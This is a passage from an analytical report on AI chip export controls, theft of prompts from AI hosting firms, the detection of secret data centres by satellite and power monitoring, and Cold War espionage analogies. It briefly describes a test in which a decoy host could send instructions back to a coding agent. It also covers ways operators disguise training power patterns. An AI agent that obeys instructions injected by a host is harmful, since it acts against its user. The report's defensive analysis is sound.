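An electronic check can limit where a chip could be by timing its reply to a message. A computer at a known location sends the message, and the chip answers using a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of *t* seconds means the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. If a computer in Singapore gets its answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The check fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine.

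Supporters say such checks need no off switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. The clause it quotes is weaker, providing only that the law must not be read as requiring a mechanism, such as a kill switch, that hinders the chip. A company could still add one voluntarily, and the clause is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

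The industry's objections have also weakened. In March 2026 a trade association that includes Nvidia called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for proving where each chip is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records are used in Commerce Department audits. In its earlier statement Nvidia had defended optional software that users control, but the tool is now mandatory for these firms. The records could also give Washington a partial map of other countries'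 AI capacity.

Earlier in November, lawmakers told Reuters that Congress was more likely to act after news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (Reuters, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegation groundless (Xinhua, *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO*, 2026), and Nvidia's board saw no reason to believe that any secrets were compromised (EconoTimes, *China Tells U.S. Not to Use Nvidia Spy Allegations*, 2026). Huang resigned, but the board reinstated him on 23 November.

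Negotiators put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, whose text they released on 8 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

### Chinese accusations and the move to domestic chips

China also accuses the United States of hacking its institutions directly. In 2022 Chinese authorities blamed the NSA for a break-in at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In October 2025 they accused the NSA of a long hacking campaign against the centre that keeps China's national time. Neither target was an AI developer. In January 2025 Chinese state media traced attacks on DeepSeek's service to American internet addresses, but this is weak evidence of American involvement because attackers anywhere can rent American servers.

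Suspicion has not ended demand for American chips. Reports emerged in November 2026 that Northwestern Polytechnical had bought several of Nvidia's H200 chips despite American controls. A foreign ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the purchase, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

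Beijing has tried to reduce its dependence on foreign chips without depriving its developers of compute. After the 2025 summons, officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. The Washington Examiner, citing Reuters, reports that in January 2026 officials allowed three of the largest technology companies to buy the stronger H200 while continuing to promote domestic chips.

Chinese chips avoid the risk of a back door added by an American designer, but China can't yet make enough of them to match what Nvidia could supply. Chinese chips also don't prevent other kinds of spying, such as break-ins like the NSA's at Huawei.

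### The 2026 breaches at hosting firms

Hosting firms run models, often open-weight ones, for other companies, and so handle many customers' data. Fireworks AI, an American host with more than 10,000 customers, discovered a break-in on 6 October 2026. The intruders had stolen billing details and digital credentials, and investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money. Later that month, criminals attacked a cloud provider that Fireworks used, and an intruder used that provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and took more data, including customers' datasets.

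Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the breaches also affected some customers of Notion, a workplace software company that had used Fireworks to run some of its AI features. A Notion customer's data could therefore be at risk from a break-in at a cloud provider three companies away that the customer had probably never heard of.

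Fireworks did not blame a state for either breach. A state could still exploit the same weak points, or buy what criminals steal.

A few weeks later the security company Dragos published an experiment that exposed longer-running thefts. Between July and November its researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services, each hiding a unique web link or password. If anyone used a link or password, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read. They found that attackers had been inside three hosting firms for months without the firms noticing, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Some of the stolen prompts carried a setting that is supposed to prevent storage, but it didn't stop intruders from copying prompts as they arrived.

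In the largest breach, the thief tried some of the stolen cloud passwords within hours. That speed looks more like crime than patient espionage, though it doesn't identify the thief.

Some companies read users' prompts without needing to break in. Some resellers that offered models at the lowest prices logged what customers typed. Dragos sent AI models marked prompts containing links, and a Chinese AI developer, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of those sent to its models. Some of these prompts had gone through American hosts that resell the models. In one case, somebody posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

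That is good evidence that the developer kept prompts and that people could look them up. It doesn't show that Chinese intelligence read them, and the automatic visits may have been an attempt to collect web pages for training. A large American provider also kept visiting one hidden link for more than two months.

### Why prompts are intelligence

People tell an AI system what they are trying to do and where they are stuck. A chemist who asks about one step reveals what the laboratory is making and which part doesn't work yet. An official who asks for help with a negotiating paper may reveal the government's fallback position before ministers have agreed on it. Prompts can therefore reveal what people are still working out, which is harder to learn from intercepted letters and calls because those usually contain what someone has already decided to tell another person.

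Coding agents send their hosts more than the user's questions. In a test described by the security company Security Arsenal, a decoy host received a developer's conversation history, file listings and the list of tools the agent could run on the developer's computer. A hostile host could also have sent back instructions for the agent to follow, which would have let it interfere as well as read information.

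A large collection of prompts may reveal more than any single one. If engineers at several companies start asking about the same unusual material, a spy who sees their prompts may infer a secret project that none of them mentioned. Sorting through so much text once took many analysts, but language models can now do much of it. Governments can keep their most sensitive questions off commercial services by running models on classified networks, but suppliers, universities and junior officials are less likely to have that option.

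### States that depend on another country's models

Most governments that use frontier models rely on companies in the United States or China. Woodward and Rogoyski apply an idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued that a state at the hub of a network can cut others off or watch what passes through it. A country whose ministries use a foreign model is exposed to both risks. American courts can order American companies to hand over data they store abroad, and a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

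The American licensing order of June 2026 showed that the risk of being cut off was real. International access to the more widely used of Anthropic's two models did not return until 1 July. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could restrict future Chinese models too.

Reliance on foreign AI chips, data centres and service providers can be compared with reliance on GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Russia, China and even America's European allies spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Copying the leaders is harder in AI, because a navigation system can serve for decades but a frontier model falls behind within months.

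A cheaper option for a state is to run an open-weight model on domestic machines. The prompts then stay in the country, and no foreign company can switch the model off. However, the model will be some months behind the best, and it may have hidden behaviour that the state's own tests miss. The state will probably also have to buy the chips from Nvidia.

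## What rivals can see from outside

A state can learn a lot about a rival's AI programme without breaking into a company or querying its models. Arms-control specialists use the term "national technical means" for the satellites, sensors and interception that one state uses to observe another without its cooperation. Private researchers can now do part of this work, because anyone can buy satellite images and read building permits or research papers.

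### Satellite images

Cooling equipment makes a large AI data centre easy to recognise from above. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory: big cooling units on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

Epoch AI's researchers find most sites through news reports, company announcements and earlier databases. They then buy high-resolution images and count the cooling units. Using the specifications of hundreds of products, they worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. This lets them estimate IT power, the power that the computing equipment can use:

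IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed almost exactly the same capacity.

Epoch AI thinks that 80 per cent of its estimates of data centres' IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure is usually between 71 and 140. The researchers tuned the model on some of the data they used to check it, so it may be less accurate for unfamiliar sites. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. A first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.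 Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the missing sites are probably not secret, since the group concentrates on large, recent data centres. It acknowledges that the many sites under 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of compute.

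An owner could try to hide a site underground, under water or inside a larger industrial plant. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site with the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips is technically feasible but would be extremely difficult to maintain. Satellites could probably follow its construction, but would have much more trouble finding it once it was built. A mine or an excavated cavity would be easier to maintain. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a simpler option, which is to keep undeclared chips at a known data centre.

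### Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site

The estimate for Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, draws on both images and other records. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, identified three groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One group had so few cooling towers that it was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two groups appeared complete, and their cooling equipment suggested 286 megawatts of IT power.

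The researchers then looked for signs that the buildings were running, and found them at three of the four. They saw what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and coloured ghost images around some of the fans. These ghost images appear when a fan is moving, because a satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a lower figure of 170 megawatts for the site's current IT power. It leaves out the building that wasn't running and assumes that only about 76 per cent of the racks were in use. That rate was reported for the surrounding district, and satellite images could not have shown the empty racks.

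A satellite could not identify the chips either. Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. To compare these with American chips, they converted the total into 81,000 H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

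Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1.112 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger has about 7 per cent of its capacity. Even if the Colossus figure were exact, the interval for Horinger would put the share anywhere between 3 and 13 per cent, so the 7 per cent is imprecise, but it is safe to conclude that Horinger is far smaller.

Horinger uses about 18 per cent as much IT power as Colossus 2, but Huawei's chips need roughly two and a half times as much electricity for the same work. An analyst who had the images but not the sales records, and so judged the site by power alone, would have overestimated its computing capacity by that factor.

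The comparison covers two sites rather than two countries. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but their search could have missed one that China wanted to hide.

### Heat and electricity use

Thermal images can help show whether a finished data centre is working. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. The satellite company SatVu, which sells such images, claimed to DataCentreNews UK that it can record heat by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and that a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. Thermal images don't show what the computers are doing.

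Electricity records are more informative. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that an observer who can measure the energy reaching a data centre should be able to estimate roughly how many calculations are done there. Horinger shows that this estimate depends on knowing which chips the data centre uses. A foreign state would also have to obtain the records, probably by hacking the power company or recruiting someone who works there. The owner can avoid the public grid by generating electricity on site, but a power station large enough for a frontier data centre is also visible.

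### How visible 100,000 accelerators would be

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 AI chips, or accelerators, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. The total is

100,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 140,000 kilowatts = 140 megawatts

The figure of 1.4 kilowatts is reasonable for H100s. Parshall (2026) estimates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that an H100 and its share of the server actually use about 1 kilowatt, and that cooling adds 30 to 110 per cent. The site could therefore draw 130 to 210 megawatts. At 140 megawatts, it would use as much electricity as roughly 117,000 American homes.

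A site of this size would be very hard to hide from a satellite. It would need about five cooling towers like those at Google's Omaha building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect unconcealed data centres above about 10 megawatts, a fourteenth of this site's load. It estimates that 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres, so 100,000 would need roughly 20,000 square metres, or nearly three football pitches.

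Splitting the chips among more sites changes what an observer would see.

| Number of sites | Chips at each | Load at each | Likely appearance from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 140 MW | Huge cooling plant and substation |
| 10 | 10,000 | 14 MW | Cooling towers, unusual on so small a building |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 1,000 | 100 | 140 kW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

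Each of the ten sites would still exceed the 10-megawatt threshold, but only slightly. That threshold comes from one open-source study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that such a small test doesn't establish the smallest site that can be found, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. But they also think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

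Ten sites also give an observer ten chances to find one. If each had a 30 per cent chance of discovery, independent of the others, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. But the observer would find only three on average and might conclude that the programme had 30,000 chips. The 30 per cent is invented, and the chances would not be independent, because the same disguise could protect all ten sites or a single supplier could expose them all.

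Splitting training across sites is also difficult for the owner, because the chips ordinarily exchange updates so often that developers want them in the same building. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which this cut the necessary connection speed by a factor of a hundred. It warns that frontier training could become hard to detect physically within a decade, but says it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. Answering customers' questions is much easier to divide, because each site can hold its own copy of the finished model.

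### Permits and company statements

Permits can reveal a data centre before it is built. Backup generators pollute the air, so an American developer normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. Applications may also include the address, the owner and blueprints. Epoch AI compared six sources on OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including images and direct reports of power capacity, and got figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building.

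Plans can change after the documents are filed. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, so an analyst who relied on the documents would have expected it too soon. Developers can also apply through companies with unfamiliar names, as Google did when it negotiated for a site in Texas as Sharka LLC. This hides the owner for a time, but the building can still be seen. Fewer documents are available in China, although a local government notice helped Epoch AI date the completion of one of the Horinger buildings.

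### Chip purchases and smuggling records

Few companies make advanced chips, so their sales are a good guide to how much compute exists. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in AI chip production involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect further work could trace most of the rest but leave about a million unexplained, which is a rough ceiling on the size of any hidden cluster. Tracing the owner doesn't always reveal where the chips are.

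Estimates for China are less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates by the newsletter's staff. The first, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, comes from adding up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented Western capacity. The second, about 2.8 million, comes from estimating how much computing China's AI industry needs. The second estimate adds only limited support to the first, because the analyst who made it had seen the first result and said his own method involved much more guesswork.

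Smuggling records can miss the biggest leaks. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million chip dies from TSMC (a die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits). They provided as much compute as about a million H100s, more than a third of ChinaTalk's total for all of China. Estimates of smuggling at the time were typically in the tens of thousands of chips. The scheme became public after TechInsights, a Canadian firm, took a Huawei product apart.

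Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling from evidence of how chips leave the legal supply chain and how many sellers offer them inside China. It draws on investigative journalism and court cases, such as the indictment of Supermicro employees accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI can only guess at the activity of smugglers whom nobody has caught or written about. A developer can also avoid importing chips by renting them in another country.

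### Job moves, papers and released models

Hiring can reveal a developer's plans. If a company that trains models hires a team of chip designers, it probably intends to make its own chips. But rivals can't tell from a job advertisement whether the work will succeed, and staff can leave their employer off public profiles. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight verification proposals, and only two of them include monitoring researchers' employment.

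Rivals can learn methods directly from published papers, though developers choose what to leave out, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. They can also learn from a sudden stop in publication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A developer that wanted to avoid such attention could keep publishing on less important subjects.

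A released model is the best evidence of what a developer can do because rivals can test it for themselves, though the developer can hold back its best model. If the developer also publishes the weights, rivals can see the model's size and design.

### The chance of detecting a secret data centre

The most detailed estimates, in Parshall's study, are for a government searching its own territory. He estimates how many inspections a year the United States would need for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one part of a secret training run within two years. The smallest hidden site he considers draws about 26 kilowatts and has 16 H100 chips, the largest group that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered.

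Even this small site would stand out if it had its own electricity meter. Most businesses use far less power at night, but a training site runs around the clock. In one measured sample, only 0.8 per cent of the buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts had a similarly steady load. Power companies already find hidden users of this size. In the early 2010s, thieves in British Columbia were taking about 850 gigawatt-hours a year for illegal cannabis farms, each drawing perhaps 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

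A site that shares the meter of a larger business is much harder to spot. Parshall assumes that the business must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, or the increase would be noticeable. About 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips on that basis. A training run of 10^26 operations, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, would need 131 of them. If inspectors visit *n* of the *N* possible sites at random and *k* contain hidden chips, the chance of missing them all is approximately

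(1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*

With these numbers, 5,300 visits over two years bring the chance down to 5 per cent.

| Size of training run, in operations | Inspections a year if each site has 16 chips | 128 chips | 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 24,112 | 8,239 | 329 |
| 10^26 | 2,649 | 1,627 | 329 |
| 10^27 | 267 | 181 | 77 |

Bigger training runs are easier to find because they need more hidden sites, and bigger sites are easier to find because fewer businesses could mask them. If small groups of chips could hide in very large businesses as well, finding the 10^26 run would take about 6,700 inspections a year, and finding the 10^25 run would take nearly 40,000. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

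These figures assume that meter readings are accurate, that inspectors recognise the chips whenever they visit the right place, and that nobody generates power off the grid. A country hiding a national programme could make all three assumptions false. The study is therefore a better guide to how well a government could catch a private company at home, or check a country that has agreed to inspections, than to how likely the United States is to find a secret Chinese site.

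Parshall's rule suggests that the 140-megawatt example would be hard to mask at a single site, which would need a host that used 700 megawatts. Parshall estimates that only about fifty American industrial sites use even 150 megawatts, all in well-documented industries such as oil refining and steel. Each of the ten smaller sites would need a host that used 70 megawatts.

Nuclear inspection offers a rough benchmark. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites assessments by the International Atomic Energy Agency that imply a detection probability of about 90 per cent. That agency has inspectors, declarations and decades of practice. Neither Parshall nor Koopmanschap and Barten give a percentage for a state searching across a border without any of these. The evidence supports high confidence in detecting an openly built 100-megawatt site, but little confidence in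 detecting a well-hidden 10-megawatt one.

### What outside observation misses

Satellites cannot detect advances in algorithms. At the pace of progress from 2012 to 2023, an eight-month lead in methods doubles what a developer gets from the same data centre. That difference is larger than the typical error in Epoch AI's power estimates.

Outsiders also can't measure the capabilities of a model that its developer keeps private. They learned of the cryptographic findings of December 2026 only because Anthropic and OpenAI announced them. Both companies' data centres would have looked the same from outside if the models had found nothing.

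Rivals who can measure a building's power use can sometimes tell whether it is training a model or serving customers. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Serving customers produces a more irregular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks the training rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the program recognised at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

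They then simulated an operator who tried to disguise the rhythm. The most effective disguise evaded detection in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but the program still detected at least 87 per cent of the runs over a whole day. In small-scale training tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar cycle could cause false alarms. Their method also needs a trustworthy meter at the site that takes at least two readings a second. A treaty might allow an inspector to have one installed, but a spy would have to plant it or break into the power company.

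Human and electronic spying can fill many of these gaps, and press leaks give some idea of how much it could reveal. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, gives the type and number of chips for a data centre that DeepSeek was still building. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talked in detail about his company's computing and the performance of Huawei's systems. An intelligence agency could learn more by recruiting a researcher or reading a team's messages.

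People can exaggerate or misunderstand what they have seen, so their reports and images work best together. If a source describes a cluster of 160,000 chips, images should eventually show enough cooling equipment for it. Images can't confirm a source's description of a new training method, which the listener can check only by trying it.

### Lessons from Cold War surveillance

American surveillance of the Soviet Union succeeded against some weapons and failed against others, depending on what each one exposed.

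On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Analysis showed that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The test had taken place in Kazakhstan five days earlier. Three days before President Truman announced it on 23 September, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The air samples proved that the bomb worked, but they gave no advance warning.

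A nuclear test sends evidence across borders, whereas a developer can finish and test an AI model in private without leaving any such trace. A public release comes closest to a nuclear test in what it proves to a rival, but the developer decides whether and when to release the model.

Missile sites were easier to count. In early 1960 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". The first successful Corona spy satellite returned its film that August. By September 1961, analysts who had studied satellite images put the number of launchers at only 10 to 25. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, also supplied evidence that the number was low.

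Large AI data centres resemble these missile sites. They take a year or more to build and stay in one place, so observers can return to them repeatedly. They are also growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Images of Horinger have already put an upper limit on estimates of computing power that might otherwise rest on rumour, as Corona did for missile numbers. But launchers had only one purpose, so the Americans could count them to learn how many missiles they might face. A count of data centres shows only how much computing a rival could devote to a new model, a weapons programme or ordinary customers.

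Satellites could count missile submarines in shipyards and harbours but could not follow them under water. The United States tracked many noisy Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed. Later Soviet submarines were quieter, probably in part because John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, had sold Moscow secrets that revealed how easily the Americans could hear the older ones.

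A scattered or hidden AI programme would be harder to find, more like submarines. A rival could use chip records to estimate roughly how many chips the programme had, but not to locate them all. Unlike a submarine, though, a data centre can't keep moving, and its power supply, maintenance staff and deliveries may reveal it over time. Today's largest known sites are much easier to find, but frontier training could become this hard to locate if developers learn to spread it across hundreds of small buildings.

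The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden even though it employed tens of thousands of people. The Soviet Union expanded it after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and ran much of it through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western agencies had reason to be suspicious, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines, and Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, confirmed Pasechnik's account and added to it after leaving for the United States in 1992.

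AI software is closest to this last case. The important facts are in the work itself and in the minds of the people doing it, and a building can look the same from outside whether it holds an ordinary model or a remarkable one. The resemblance is strongest for a secret government project. Commercial developers are easier to learn about than Biopreparat was because they sell their models, publish some of their methods and lose staff to competitors, so rivals rarely need a defector to learn about their work.

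## What atomic spies achieved, and how far AI is similar

The Soviet Union learned how to make an atomic bomb partly from people working on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first ones during the Second World War. The project was under military guard, yet Soviet agents obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, followed a stolen American design. Writers on AI security often cite the case as a warning, though the comparison with AI is closer in some respects than in others.

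### What Soviet intelligence obtained

An atomic bomb needs a metal whose nuclei can split in a very fast chain reaction. One choice is uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. The other is plutonium, which forms inside a reactor fuelled with ordinary uranium and is easier to extract. A uranium bomb can work like a gun, firing one piece of the metal into another. Plutonium would react too early in such a device and fizzle, so the Americans surrounded it with explosives that crushed it inwards, a technique called implosion. They dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and an implosion bomb on Nagasaki.

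*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) dates the main thefts. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed the Soviets a summary of the MAUD report, a secret British study that found a bomb feasible. In March 1943 the Soviets learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. Their physicists had considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator (the material that slows neutrons), which they had calculated would need enriched uranium. The news prompted them to try other arrangements, and they almost immediately found one that worked. They obtained details of the implosion bomb in 1945.

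| Source | Position | What he passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | German physicist in the British team, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1944 | A detailed description of the implosion bomb; methods of separating uranium |
| Theodore Hall | The youngest physicist at Los Alamos | A second account of implosion; methods of separating uranium |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the shaped explosives, and part of the triggering mechanism |
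| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Reactor data and small samples of uranium |
| Russell McNutt | Engineer | Plant designs for Oak Ridge, where the Americans separated uranium |

Nunn May's sample of uranium-235 weighed 162 micrograms, which was enough for laboratory measurements but not for a weapon.

### The spies' motives and the failures of counterintelligence

Most of the atomic spies acted out of political conviction. Fuchs had been a Communist activist in Germany before he fled from the Nazis to Britain. He later accepted some money from Soviet intelligence, by his own account to prove his loyalty. Nunn May did not spy for money, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Greenglass had a family tie to the network through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who passed on his information.

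Hall was a 19-year-old communist when he offered his services in 1944. Decades later, he explained that he had wanted a balance of power. In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) is somewhat suspicious of this explanation and thinks ego may have played a large part. But notes from the KGB's files show that Hall gave a similar reason in 1944, saying that the Soviet Union should keep up with the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. It also helped that the Soviet Union was then an American ally, and the United States was openly sending it weapons and industrial information. Soviet officials called the stolen material "Super Lend-Lease", after the official aid programme.

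The project's security officers listened to telephone calls and read letters, but Wellerstein notes that they caught no spies at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later testified that they had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. He had also worried about Congress discovering the cost. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared the job of finding spies. The project also needed scientists, who were scarce, and many of the best sympathised with the Soviet Union.

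American codebreakers eventually exposed several spies by reading Soviet cables, in a project called Venona. Fuchs confessed in January 1950. Hall admitted nothing, and the government dropped the matter because it did not want to reveal Venona in court, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. The public did not learn about him until the mid-1990s, when the government released the Venona cables. Historians did not identify another spy, Oscar Seborer, for about 70 years, although an informant had heard about his spying from another member of his group, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019). A government can know about a theft for decades without announcing it, which is one more reason why the lack of any publicly confirmed theft of frontier model weights is weak evidence that none has happened.

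### How the Soviets checked what they had stolen

The spies' information did little for the Soviet Union until its leaders believed it. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, suspected that the British and Americans were feeding him false information to make the Soviet Union waste money on a hopeless project. The Soviet Union did not act on the MAUD summary for about a year, though German armies were also advancing on Moscow at the time.

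A second source made the implosion design much easier for Soviet scientists to trust. Hall's account was less detailed than Fuchs's but confirmed it, and he used a different courier. To deceive Moscow, American counterintelligence would have had to control both men and make their stories agree. This confirmation mattered personally to the scientists, who expected severe punishment if the first test failed.

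Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and his colleagues still checked everything by repeating the work, because they could not be sure that Fuchs's description was completely reliable. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British and American bombs, described this in The New York Review of Books.

Agreement between two sources can show that documents are genuine, but not that the ideas in them are right. Fuchs also passed on early American plans for a hydrogen bomb, which turned out to be unworkable. The historian David Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Soviet scientists tried until early 1954 to make a practical weapon using that approach, without success. The hydrogen bomb they tested in 1953 used their own design.

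### The Smyth Report

On the weekend of 11–12 August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. Groves had commissioned it because he expected his scientists to scatter after the war and talk. He wanted it to show them what they could discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing. The report covered the separation of uranium, the building of reactors and the production of plutonium, but left out implosion.

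The Soviets could therefore use the report for an overview of the whole industry and the spies' material to fill in what its editors had removed. Soviet readers also compared the report's first and second versions sentence by sentence. They saw that the second left out a mention of reactor poisoning, in which waste products build up and stop the chain reaction, and realised that the problem was important.

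Historians disagree about how much the Smyth Report helped the Soviets. Ord thinks it was of relatively little use, because they already knew much of it from their spies. Michael Gordin, in his 2009 book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, describes it as a checklist of problems and a primer for thousands of engineers and workers. Both could be right. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, could not tell most of his colleagues what the spies had supplied, so he presented stolen ideas as his own suggestions and gained a reputation for brilliant intuition. The published report, however, could go to everyone. His workforce may therefore have learned a great deal from it, even if Kurchatov learned little.

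### The shortage of uranium

Groves had also tried to keep uranium away from other countries. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves's purchasing organisation controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium.

Gordin argues that the stolen design helped the Soviets work around their poor uranium ore. The ore was good enough for making plutonium, whereas extracting enough uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. If he is right, the failure to keep the design secret undermined the attempt to control the supply of uranium.

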